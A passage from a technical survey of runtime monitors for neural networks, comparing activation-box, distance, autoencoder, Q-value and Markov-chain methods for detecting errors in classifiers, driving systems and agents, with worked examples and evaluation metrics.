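where d is the distance that caused the false alarm, s is the number of labelled images of that class, and s* is a constant, about 300 for MNIST. For example, a false alarm at distance 1.5 with 600 labelled images moves the threshold from 1 to 1.25. The more images the class already has, the less a single false alarm changes it.

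If the network was wrong, the system saves the image under its correct label. When it has collected s* images of a new class, it gives a copy of the network a new output layer, retrains the copy to recognize that class, and builds a new region for the monitor.

Lukina and colleagues trained networks on about half the classes of five datasets, including EMNIST, which has 47 classes of handwritten characters. The monitors could ask about at most 5% of the images (10% for EMNIST). The results give the share of alarms that were correct, rather than detection or false alarm rates:

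| Dataset | Distance | Box | Softmax below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| GTSRB | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| EMNIST | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

The distance monitor did best on four datasets and worst on the traffic signs. The box monitor scored 0.54 on Fashion-MNIST, hardly better than the 0.50 of a monitor that raised alarms at random. Random alarms score that high because about half the images initially came from classes that the network did not know. In most real uses such images would be much rarer, so a smaller share of the alarms would be correct.

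Since only the distance monitor could adjust its threshold, the comparison does not isolate the benefit of measuring distance. The approach also assumes that someone can supply labels in real time, which is plausible for a household robot learning new objects but not for a car deciding whether to brake. The retrained copies were sometimes weak, reaching 54% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 79% for a network trained on all ten classes from the start.

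### Empty space inside a box

Drawing several boxes per class is the simplest way to exclude regions without training data. In the example, k-means could put (1, 2) and (3, 3) in one group and leave (2, 5) on its own. The first group then has the box [1, 3] × [2, 3], and the second has a box of zero size. The point (1, 5) falls outside both. But a box of zero size accepts only a point identical to its training point, so splitting the data too finely produces false alarms.

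In *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measured how much of the single large box the small boxes leave out. They divided the large box into equal cells and counted the cells that the small boxes touch. In their example with five points, two small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, or 28%.

They also drew boxes around the activations of training images that the network had misclassified. The monitor accepts a new input if it falls only into boxes of correctly classified images, returns "uncertain" if it falls into boxes of both kinds, and otherwise rejects it. Frequent uncertain verdicts mean either that the boxes are too large or that correct and incorrect cases have similar activations, which no choice of boxes would fix.

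In their main test, Wu and colleagues showed a digit classifier 10,000 digits and 10,000 pictures of clothing. The monitors raised few false alarms but missed many of the clothing pictures, because most of the boxes were too coarse. Smaller groups usually raised the detection rate, though the best setting differed from digit to digit. The best layer to monitor was the output layer for MNIST but usually the fourth from last for Fashion-MNIST.

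A box over d neurons has 2^d corners, however small it is. A box over 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion, while MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so almost every corner must be empty. In *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022) studied how the network classifies activations in these empty corners. They encoded the position of every training point as a string of bits, used binary decision diagrams to find the corners without training points, and kept those at the greatest Hamming distance from the data. They then drew 10 artificial activations from each of 1,000 such corners and passed them through the remaining layers. The network assigned many of them to a class with high confidence.

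To address this, they retrained only the layers after the monitored one, with equal probabilities for all classes as the target in the empty corners of the boxes. The earlier layers did not change, so the existing boxes remained valid. For the digit classifier, the largest probability in these corners fell to about 0.1, while accuracy on the test images stayed at 98.8%. The box monitor still accepts inputs in these corners, but a confidence threshold can now catch them.

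It is less clear how often real inputs reach an empty corner. Cheng, Wu and colleagues altered images until their activations fell into chosen corners, and in one case the network classified a 1 as a 4. But they often had difficulty finding such images when the corners were small, and could not rule out that some corners are unreachable.

### A guarantee against some false alarms

Tighter boxes make false alarms more likely when conditions change slightly. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) describes this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network planned a vehicle's path from camera images. Small changes in daylight triggered alarms, even though the vehicle was driving in the conditions the network was trained for.

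His solution replaces each training point with a range. For every training image, an algorithm from formal verification computes bounds on each neuron's value that hold for all images whose pixels differ from the original by at most Δ. The box then encloses these bounds. For example, if a neuron took values from 1 to 3 in training, and pixel changes of this size could shift any of them by at most 0.2, its range becomes [0.8, 3.2]. The method also works for on-off patterns. If the bounds for a neuron include values on both sides of zero, the monitor accepts either bit.

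This guarantees that an image never causes an alarm if it differs from some training image by at most Δ at every pixel. It does not guarantee that the monitor detects anything, and wider ranges can only reduce the number of alarms. On the track, the false alarm rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At 10 images a second, that means a false alarm about every 80 seconds on average, instead of every 16. Cheng reported that the detection rate for darkness, ice and a construction site stayed "roughly the same", but gave no figures. He also found that some monitors with no false alarms were of little use because they hardly ever raised an alarm.

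### Neurons that vary together

A box checks each neuron separately. Suppose that two neurons each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that they nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) both lie within the usual range of each neuron, but the second combination would be very strange. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

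D(v) = √((v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ))

Here v is the vector of activations, μ is its mean in training, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of neurons varies together. The distance is about 1.5 for (1.5, 1.5) and about 6.7 for (1.5, −1.5).

In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues trace this monitor to 2018 work by Lee and colleagues, who used it to detect unfamiliar inputs. It is also a density monitor, which raises an alarm where training points were rare. If the activations follow a single normal distribution, a larger distance always means a lower density.

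The method requires estimating far more numbers than a box does. For 4,096 neurons, a box stores 8,192 numbers, while the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries to estimate from the training data. The activations may also not be normally distributed. If a class forms two separate groups, the mean lies in the gap between them, and the monitor treats an input in that gap as familiar. A threshold derived from the normal distribution can also be wrong. About 99.7% of normally distributed values lie within three standard deviations of the mean. The tutorial recommends Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance but guarantees only about 89% within the same range.

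Henzinger and colleagues tried extending their boxes with constraints on every pair of neurons, which produces shapes called octagons. Monitoring took 121 seconds instead of 2, and octagons on one layer still detected less and raised more false alarms than plain boxes on four layers.

Other density monitors treat each neuron separately without setting a range with hard limits. In *Neuron Activation Coverage*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) combined each neuron's output with its influence on the network's decision, and measured how well the training data cover the resulting values. They reported that this method detected unfamiliar images better than 21 earlier methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

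### Why wide layers cause false alarms

A range check is more likely to raise a false alarm as the number of neurons grows. Suppose a neuron took 999 different values in training and now takes one more. If the values are continuous and exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new value is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It falls outside the training range only if it is the smallest or largest, which has a probability of 2/1,000, or 0.002.

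For a single neuron, that would be an excellent false alarm rate. But a box monitor raises an alarm if any neuron leaves its range. With 4,096 independent neurons, the probability of this is

1 − 0.998^4096 ≈ 0.9997

so about 99.97% of perfectly ordinary inputs would trigger an alarm. Layers of this width are common in language models, on which Xie and colleagues later tried monitors of this kind. The figure is only an illustration, because real neurons are correlated. If all 4,096 always moved in step, the false alarm rate would be 0.2% again, and real layers lie somewhere between these extremes.

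Adding training data lowers the false alarm rate only slowly. Under the same assumptions, a rate of 1% would require about 815,000 training examples for each class. Most designers therefore monitor fewer neurons, as Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka did with the traffic signs. With 40 independent neurons and 999 examples, the false alarm rate would be 7.7%. But the monitor may then miss unusual inputs that show up only in the other neurons.

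A monitor can also tolerate some violations. The tutorial describes a 2021 monitor by Hashemi and colleagues that defines each neuron's range by its mean and standard deviation and raises an alarm only if more than a set number of neurons leave their ranges. In the example with 4,096 neurons, an ordinary input causes about eight violations on average, and tolerating up to 16 would reduce the false alarm rate to about 0.5%. Tolerating violations is less effective when neurons are correlated, because their violations tend to occur together. A monitor that tolerates 16 violations also misses any input that pushes only a few neurons far out of range. For on-off patterns, the Hamming distance γ sets how many mismatches the monitor tolerates.

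### Unfamiliar activations and wrong answers

Henzinger and colleagues state that their monitor assumes inputs of the same class produce similar activations near the output, while inputs of different classes produce different ones. Using such a monitor to catch errors also requires assuming that an answer is probably wrong if the activations are unfamiliar. But a model can answer correctly when its activations are unfamiliar and incorrectly when they are familiar.

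A network often answers correctly even when its activations are unfamiliar. In the MNIST test of on-off patterns at γ = 0, about nine of every ten alarms were for correct answers. Networks are useful because they can handle inputs that differ somewhat from their training data, and a monitor that flags every difference removes part of that benefit. A larger γ, wider boxes and the robustness guarantee all reduce false alarms, but they also make the monitor miss more errors.

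Wrong answers with familiar activations are harder to detect. In the same test, 37 of the 119 misclassified digits produced exactly the same pattern as some correctly classified training image of the predicted class. No choice of γ would catch them, since γ = 0 is already the strictest setting. A monitor that uses boxes or distances might separate some of these cases because it keeps more detail than one bit per neuron. But activations near the output, like logits, have lost much of the information in the image. A probe trained on labelled failures can learn which activations tend to accompany errors, but it needs a collection of such failures and also misses errors whose activations look like those of correct answers.

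Henzinger and colleagues suggest running a second kind of detector in parallel to catch unknown objects whose activations fall inside a box. They tried checking the softmax confidence score of every input that the boxes accepted, but found no combination that was clearly better.

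## Monitors that predict failures of driving systems and control agents

Confidence scores and activation monitors usually judge one input at a time. A car's steering network may produce ten outputs a second, and a single poor one rarely matters, but a run of them can take the car off the road. Some researchers have therefore built monitors that track a system over time and try to raise an alarm before it fails. For these monitors, the warning time between the alarm and the failure matters as much as the detection rate. They are also the older monitors best suited to language models, which generate text in steps.

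### SelfOracle: unfamiliar images as a warning

*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco, Calzana and colleagues, 2019) presents SelfOracle, a monitor for cars whose network turns camera images directly into steering angles. In a new scene, nobody knows the exact right angle or how large an error has to be to matter. The paper therefore defines a misbehaviour as a failure of the whole car, either a collision or a departure from the road.

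Unexpected conditions are by definition missing from the training data, so SelfOracle learns only from normal driving. Its signal comes from an autoencoder, a second network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from that code. It learns to do this well for images like those in its training set and tends to do it badly for others. The signal is the average squared difference between the original image x and the rebuilt image x′:

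d(x, x′) = (1/n) · Σ_i (x_i − x′_i)²

Here n is the number of pixel values, counting each colour separately. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold without examples of failure, by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive quantities, to the errors from normal driving. The designer picks an acceptable false alarm rate ε and sets the threshold so that a fraction ε of the fitted distribution lies above it. One of their fitted curves has a shape parameter of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of about 0.038 and a threshold of about 0.056 for ε = 5% or 0.065 for ε = 1%.

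A single odd frame has little effect on the car, so SelfOracle compares the average error over the last k frames with the threshold. With k = 5 and a usual error of 0.04, one frame with an error of 0.10 raises the average to only 0.052, which does not trigger an alarm at ε = 5%. If the error stays at 0.10, the average passes the threshold on the second frame. A larger k would remove more false alarms but leave less warning time.

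Stocco and colleagues ran their tests in a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company, using three tracks and three steering networks. They added darkness, rain, snow and fog, whose intensity rose and fell during each run. The cars made 72 runs of two laps each at up to 30 mph, mostly in these altered conditions and otherwise in normal ones. The researchers cut the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about 3 seconds. An alarm counted as correct only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames before a failure, which left just over 4 seconds to react.

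| Version | Detection rate | False alarms, altered conditions | False alarms, normal conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, ε = 5% | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Variational autoencoder, ε = 1% | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple autoencoder, ε = 5% | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Simple autoencoder, ε = 1% | 60% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| DeepRoad, ε = 5% | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

A variational autoencoder learns a probability distribution over codes, which made little difference here. DeepRoad, an earlier method that Stocco and colleagues had to reimplement, measures how far an image is from a sample of training images. In their results, the setting that detects 77% of failures has a false alarm rate of 4.6% even in normal conditions, not the 1% given in the paper's introduction.

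With 3-second windows, a false alarm rate of 4.6% means roughly one false alarm a minute, which few drivers would tolerate. The stricter setting reduces this to about one every 25 minutes but misses 44% of the failures. In altered conditions at the looser setting, only 28% of the alarms preceded a failure. These figures leave out repeated false alarms in consecutive windows, on the assumption that the car would already be responding to the first.

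Stocco and colleagues also varied the warning time and found that performance hardly fell when they required the alarm about 6 seconds before a failure. They caution that this result may be partly due to their test design, because they made the bad weather build up gradually and the images were already unusual long before the car got into trouble. The rain may have triggered the early alarm, and the crash may have followed because heavy rain often leads to one.

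The only connection between SelfOracle and the steering network is that both were trained on the same images, which *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes as the main criticism of the method. Like any input monitor, SelfOracle produces the same signal for the same images, regardless of how good the steering network is.

### SMARLA: learning from earlier failures

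In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) took their signal from the monitored system itself and trained the monitor on that system's failures. They studied reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agents use Q-learning, in which a network estimates a Q-value, Q(s, a), for each action a available in state s. The Q-value is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action. Zolfagharian and colleagues call the monitor black-box, but it needs the Q-values as well as the chosen actions, so it is closer to grey-box in the classification by access.

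An agent may pass through hundreds of thousands of different states, far too many for a monitor to learn about one by one. SMARLA groups them by dividing every Q-value by a constant d and rounding up. Two states belong to the same abstract state if the results agree for every action:

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉ for all a

For example, suppose an agent has two actions and d = 0.5. States with Q-values of (4.31, 3.95) and (4.45, 3.80) both become (9, 8), so the monitor treats them as identical. A state with (4.31, 3.45) becomes (9, 7) and counts as different. States that look nothing alike can be grouped together if the agent expects similar rewards from them.

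To train the monitor, the researchers ran the agent thousands of times and labelled each run, or episode, as safe or unsafe. They represented each episode as a list of zeros and ones that records which abstract states the agent visited, and trained a random forest to predict the label from this list. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random sample of the data, whose predictions are averaged. While the agent runs, the monitor updates the list after every step and computes a new probability that the episode will be unsafe.

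The alarm doesn't depend on that probability alone. SMARLA computes a 95% confidence interval from the spread σ of the predictions across m trees, and raises an alarm when the upper end reaches 50%:

mean + 1.96 · σ/√m ≥ 0.5

This rule is cautious, but the interval describes only how precisely the trees' average has been estimated. With a mean of 0.46, a spread of 0.3 and 100 trees, the upper end is 0.52, which triggers the alarm. With 400 trees it would be 0.49, which would not trigger the alarm, although the evidence about the agent is the same.

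Zolfagharian and colleagues tested SMARLA on three simulated tasks, using 1,000 new episodes of each. In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright, and an episode is unsafe if the cart strays too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to get up a hill and must not cross the left border. In Highway Driving, the agent drives fast on a three-lane road and must not hit other vehicles.

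| Task | Violations predicted | False alarm rate | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 1% | 41 | 104 |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 0.2% | 21 | 74 |
| Highway Driving | 40 of 59 | 4.8% | 4 | 3 |

The results in the first two rows are impressive. In Cart-Pole, the alarm came with an average of 71% of the episode remaining. Raising the alarm only when the lower end of the interval reached 50% removed all 11 false alarms but shortened the warning by about 21 steps.

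The monitor performed worst on Highway Driving, the most realistic task. It missed almost a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. The paper reports that about 45% of the episode remained when the monitor raised an alarm, which amounts to three steps on average and sometimes only one. These collisions happened after about seven steps on average, so the high accuracy that the paper reports from step 10 onwards would come too late for many of them. Counting how often the agent visited each abstract state improved accuracy late in the episodes but raised the number of false alarms from 46 to 67.

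SelfOracle raises an alarm when a scene is unlike its training data, whereas SMARLA ignores any abstract state that never occurred in training and relies on the others. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent in such states instead, but found them rare. Ignoring them was reasonable in their tests, where the new episodes came from the same agent in the same simulator. Their results don't cover changes in the environment, which could make new abstract states common.

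### Computing the risk from a Markov chain

SMARLA learns the link between states and failure directly from labelled episodes. If the designer knows how likely the system is to move from each state to each other state, she can calculate the risk instead. A Markov chain is a model of this kind, in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. Here is an invented chain for a car:

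| From | To centred | To drifting | To off the road | To parked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Drifting | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

Once the car is off the road or parked, it stays there. Let r_h(s) be the probability of leaving the road within h steps from state s. It is the average of the risks of the possible next states, with one step fewer to go:

r_h(s) = Σ_s′ P(s, s′) · r_{h−1}(s′)

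The risk is always 1 for "off the road" and 0 for "parked". Within one step, the risk is 0 for a centred car and 0.20 for a drifting one. Within two steps, it is 0.08 · 0.20 = 0.016 for the centred car and 0.30 · 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.26 for the drifting one. Within three steps, the risks are about 0.035 and 0.286.

With no limit on the number of steps, the risk r satisfies r(centred) = 0.90 · r(centred) + 0.08 · r(drifting) and r(drifting) = 0.50 · r(centred) + 0.30 · r(drifting) + 0.20. This gives a risk of 0.53 for the centred car and 0.67 for the drifting one, which is much less useful for an alarm because the risk is high in both states. Over three steps, drifting is about eight times as risky as driving in the centre, so a threshold of 10% separates the two states. The designer should probably choose a horizon only slightly longer than the time the response needs.

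In practice the monitor has to infer the state from sensor readings. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance that the car is drifting, and a sensor then indicates drifting. If the sensor gives that reading 80% of the time when the car drifts and 10% of the time when it is centred, the probability of drifting rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%. Weighting the three-step risks by the updated probabilities gives 0.47 · 0.286 + 0.53 · 0.035, or about 15%. A chain whose states can be observed only through such readings is called a hidden Markov model.

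### Learning the probabilities

The calculation depends on accurate transition probabilities, which are hardest to estimate for rare transitions. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) replaces each probability with an interval and computes the highest risk that any values within the intervals allow. For example, if the probability of going from drifting to off the road is known only to be between 0.1 and 0.3, the monitor uses the value in that range that gives the highest risk. If the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the monitor's risk estimate is never lower than the risk computed from the true probabilities.

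Every interval starts out almost as wide as possible and narrows as simulated runs come in. The update treats the old bound as if it came from n earlier observations. If the system has now visited a state N times and moved on to a particular next state k times, a bound b becomes

(n · b + k)/(n + N)

If the bounds start at 0.01 and 0.99 with n = 10, a transition seen in 18 of 90 visits gets an interval from 0.18 to 0.28. When new data are inconsistent with the old interval, the method uses a smaller n so the bounds move faster. It also looks for sequences of observations where the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and runs more simulations from there. Skurka and colleagues prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities with enough data if the designer has specified the right states.

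The tests of the interval monitor used models of an aircraft landing while vehicles cross the runway, of two robots avoiding each other, and of the board game snakes and ladders. The true probabilities were available, so each monitor could be compared with the ideal one. The interval monitor missed fewer dangerous cases than the ideal monitor on nearly all the smaller models, with only slightly more false alarms. A monitor that used single estimates instead of intervals underestimated the risk in almost half the cases on one robot model. Two monitors that learned directly from data, without a model of the states, were less accurate with the same amount of data. One of them was designed for systems without randomness, but the tested systems involved randomness.

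The comparison favors the method, since the test systems were themselves Markov models and the learner had access to their states. When Skurka and colleagues withheld some state variables in snakes and ladders, the interval monitor sometimes underestimated the risk. On the largest models, with more than 10,000 states, no learned monitor came close to the ideal. The interval monitor is also slow. With 2,161 states, one estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 0.003 milliseconds for a simple regression.

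### From vehicle states to text

Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the entire prefix, because the probabilities of the next token depend only on the prefix. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion prefixes of three tokens, and almost every longer prefix occurs only once. A monitor can't estimate the risk of such a prefix by counting what happened next, so it needs a much smaller set of abstract states.

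Physics suggests how to define a vehicle's states, since its position and speed largely determine what can happen next. Skurka and colleagues use such knowledge to decide which transitions between states are possible. In a related robotics example from Ferreira and colleagues, the rule that a robot must not hit a person translates easily into a comparison between the robot's braking distance and the distance that a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. The rule doesn't translate into a condition on the pixels of a camera image, and tokens and hidden states are like pixels in this respect. A neuron's value has no physical unit, and no physical law determines which values can follow it.

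Xie and colleagues mention SMARLA among the earlier monitors, but none of the eight methods in their language-model benchmark predicts failures from a sequence of states. *LUNA*, a 2023 framework by Song, Xie and colleagues, does build abstract states for language models. It compresses a model's hidden states to a few dimensions, groups them into cells or clusters, and estimates the transition probabilities between the groups. This resembles SMARLA, with hidden states in place of Q-values. LUNA then uses labelled outputs to interpret each group. If 30% of the outputs that pass through a group are false, the group has a risk of 30%, and so does every new prefix that lands in it. Two prefixes in the same group therefore get the same risk, even though they can lead to very different outcomes, for instance when only one of them contains an earlier mistake.

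In *Systematic Rectification of Language Models via Dead-end Analysis* (2023), Cao, Fatemi and colleagues estimated the risk of toxic text without building a chain. In reinforcement learning, a dead end is a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does next, such as a car going too fast to stop before a wall. They extended the idea to outcomes that are only probable, and trained a second, smaller model to estimate how likely a text is to end up toxic after each possible next token. The method caps each token's probability at one minus that risk, so a token with a probability of 0.6 and an estimated risk of 0.7 is cut to 0.3. They reported less toxic text from several models, including GPT-3. The method steers the output instead of raising an alarm, but a monitor could use the same risk estimate, and detectors trained on labelled prefixes estimate something similar.

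A language model also needs less warning than a car, because it can stop between one token and the next. A car at 30 mph covers more than 50 metres in the 4 seconds that SelfOracle's tests allowed, and needs some of that distance to brake. If the system holds back each passage until the monitor has checked it, an alarm at the first harmful sentence is early enough, and the monitor doesn't have to predict anything. The monitor does have to predict harm if words appear on the screen as the model writes them. This is harder than predicting a car's failure, because a single word can turn a warning into an instruction, while a car's position and speed change gradually.

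## Measuring a monitor by its effect on the whole system

A detection rate counts every error equally, but overlooking a pedestrian in a car's path is much more dangerous than overlooking one on the pavement. The rate also doesn't account for harm caused by the monitor's response, such as when the car brakes for no reason on a motorway. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposed comparing the same system's outcomes with and without its monitor.

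### Separate returns for safety and for the mission

The method gives the system two rewards at each time step. The safety reward is high in safe situations and low in unsafe ones, such as a collision. The mission reward measures progress on the system's task, such as driving to a destination. The safety return R_S(x) and the mission return R_M(x) are the sums of these rewards over all the steps that follow an input x. Both returns depend on the network's answer, whether the monitor raises an alarm, and how the system responds.

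The measures compare the network alone (f), the network with its monitor (f, m), and an ideal network that is always right (f*):

safety gain = E[R_S(x; f, m) − R_S(x; f)]

residual hazard = E[R_S(x; f*) − R_S(x; f, m)]

availability cost = E[R_M(x; f) − R_M(x; f, m)]

E is the average over the operating domain, which is all the situations in which the system should work, weighted by their likelihood. The safety gain is the hazard the monitor removes, the residual hazard is what remains, and the availability cost is the useful work the system loses. Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the hazard of the network without a monitor.

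Designers cannot list every situation or predict all its consequences, so they average over a labelled test set and estimate the returns with a simple rule. The simplest rule sets the safety return to 0 if a wrong answer gets through and to 1 otherwise. It sets the mission return to 0 if the monitor stops a correct answer and to 1 otherwise. The safety gain is then the detection rate times the share of wrong answers, and the availability cost is the false alarm rate times the share of correct answers.

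Under this rule, the new measures contain the same information as the ordinary scores and can be harder to interpret. Guerin and colleagues applied the rule to two monitors of an image classifier, using photographs, some with altered brightness. The monitor that used the classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074 and an availability cost of 0.154. In rates, this means it stopped 23% of the wrong answers and 23% of the correct ones, so random alarms would have done as well.

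### What changes when the consequences count

The measures are more informative when the returns describe what happens to the system. Guerin and colleagues evaluated two further monitors both ways:

| System and rule | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, errors of the pedestrian detector | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car, accidents and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
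| Drone, each proposed landing zone | 0.805 | 0.195 | – |
| Drone, the zone finally selected | 0.108 | 0.212 | – |

Researchers ran 53 simulations in which a car drove through a city until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked vehicles. The simulations included disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The car's monitor checked for low contrast in the image and for detections that appeared too suddenly, and any alarm stopped the car. The monitor did well at catching the detector's errors, with a detection rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 9%. But without the monitor, accidents occurred in 15% of the simulations, or about eight, and it prevented only half of them.

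The monitor also reduced driving time by 80 percentage points. An alarm ended the drive, so all the frames after a false alarm were lost, whereas the first rule had counted only one frame as lost. The simulation probably exaggerates this loss, since a real car could drive on after a needless stop. But the simulated car could stop instantly, which made the monitor look safer than it would be on a road.

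A drone had to find a place to land in an emergency. A network labelled each pixel of a camera image and proposed zones free of roads and buildings, and a monitor re-examined those zones at higher resolution. If the monitor rejected every zone, the drone opened a parachute where it was. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured on individual zones, but only 34% when measured on the final landing place. Rejecting a safe zone can be dangerous when no other is available, so a false alarm here reduces safety as well as availability, and the monitor's safety gain can even be negative.

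### Why safety gain alone rewards constant alarms

Suppose that 30 of 100 outputs are wrong. Monitor A raises an alarm on everything. Monitor B catches 24 of the 30 wrong outputs and stops 7 of the 70 correct ones. Counting one unit for each wrong output let through and one for each correct output suppressed, and dividing by 100, gives:

| | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
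| No monitor | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Monitor A | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Monitor B | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

Monitor A has the highest possible safety gain, even though all it does is switch the network off. Residual hazard always equals 0.30 minus the safety gain, so it gives the same ranking. Only the availability cost shows that A suppresses every useful output.

Which monitor is better depends on the stated returns. If letting a wrong output through is c times as bad as suppressing a correct one, the total loss is 30c with no monitor, 6c + 7 with B and 70 with A. B is the best choice when c is between about 0.3 and 10.5. Above 10.5, the six errors that B misses outweigh the correct outputs it lets through, and not using the network at all would be better. This calculation assumes that suppressing an output is itself harmless, which was not true for the drone.

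Random alarms can also produce a high safety gain. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compares five monitors for a network that detects cars. The monitor that raised alarms at random had the highest safety gain, 0.202, with an availability cost of 0.236. The paper's own monitor, which learns rules about weather, time of day and image quality, had a safety gain of 0.018 and an availability cost of 0.014. Small differences in these results mean little, because safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same images, but the totals range from 0.40 to 0.47.

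The results changed when the researchers counted a missed car only if missing it could lead to a collision with a stopped car ahead. A neural network had the highest safety gain, but it rejected about 77% of the harmless images. The paper's own monitor rejected only about 3% of them but prevented none of the dangerous errors. There were only about a dozen such errors among roughly 2,300 images, too few to rank the monitors reliably.

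### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

A designer also has to decide which cases count as hazards. Many papers on monitoring treat every unfamiliar input as a hazard, assuming that a network is reliable on data like its training data and unreliable elsewhere. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should detect the network's errors instead. They call the inputs that a network handles correctly its model scope. A perfect monitor would reject exactly the inputs outside this scope, so two networks trained on the same data may need different monitors.

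One of their objections is that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. When they increased the brightness of CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and 38%. Someone has to decide at which step the photographs become unfamiliar. If they become unfamiliar at the first step, a perfect detector of unfamiliar photographs would reject four correct answers for every wrong one at that brightness.

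Their main experiment tested how much such a perfect detector would help. They simulated it with the labels of 27 test sets, running two networks on each set. The sets contained new classes, altered images or adversarial attacks. New classes are the most favourable case, because the network's answer is always wrong. Even with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in most tests, since the networks also misclassified some familiar images. On altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share and also rejected many correct answers.

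These percentages depend heavily on how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a network is right on 94% of familiar images and 1% of all images show new classes. Out of 10,000 images, it misclassifies all 100 images of new classes and 594 familiar ones. A perfect detector of new classes would miss those 594, or 86% of all errors.

Which monitor looks best also depends on whether the target is errors or unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues compared six real monitors and found that the box monitor caught the largest share of errors but not of unfamiliar images. They also found that a simple box monitor caught 77% of errors instead of 75% when they drew the boxes without misclassified training images. A designer who only wanted to detect unfamiliar images would have no reason to leave those images out.

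In the runway experiment of Dario and colleagues, a monitor of brightness and other image properties rejected 20% of the ordinary test images that the network got wrong and 19% of those it got right, so its alarms were almost unrelated to the network's errors. A box monitor on the network's outputs also caught 20% of the errors, but rejected only 8% of the correct answers.

The results were very different on corrupted images. With strong noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The image monitor rejected every image, while the box monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because it examines the runways that the network has detected and has nothing to examine when the network misses the runway. With moderate blur, the image monitor also rejected every image, even though the network was right on 58% of them. Dario and colleagues accept these needless rejections because they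 expect such corruption to be rare. They recommend using the image monitor first and then the box monitor on the images that pass.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that many of the same methods, which use confidence scores or distances between activations, don't properly measure unfamiliarity either. A network can be uncertain about a familiar input, and an input from the same source as the training data can have unusual activations. They report that larger models and more training data do not fix this mismatch.

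### Conditions that nobody has foreseen

The best argument for detecting unfamiliar inputs is that nobody can label a network's errors in advance for unknown conditions. Engineers can record the data and label it later, as Ferreira and colleagues note, but those labels come too late for a car driving in its first snowstorm. Engineers can add an alarm for unfamiliar inputs as a precaution without knowing how the network will fail.

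However, the same lack of data makes it impossible to measure how well that precaution works. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) points out that engineers can measure a detector's false alarm rate on ordinary data, but have no representative sample of inputs outside the intended scope. They can compare detectors on chosen examples, but this does not give the true detection rate of any of them. Detection rates are easier to measure for specific, foreseeable cases. For example, if half of all uses outside the scope occur because a vehicle has left Germany, and the system detects this 99% of the time, it catches at least 49.5% of all uses outside the scope.

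The argument is strongest against monitors trained on labelled failures and does not apply to box monitors, which don't need labelled failures. Guérin and colleagues say the two targets are for evaluating a monitor, not for building one. They recommend testing on unfamiliar inputs but counting the network's errors as what the monitor should catch. Ferreira and colleagues add that the tests should cover every threat identified by a safety analysis. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds against unforeseen threats, also counts misclassifications. Such tests still can't show how a monitor will perform in conditions that nobody thought to include.

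More recently, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal representation lacks the meaningful features on which its final stage relies. This check could catch a confident answer to a normal-looking image without requiring the correct answer during operation. But the network could still make a mistake when all the features are present.

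### When there are no fixed classes

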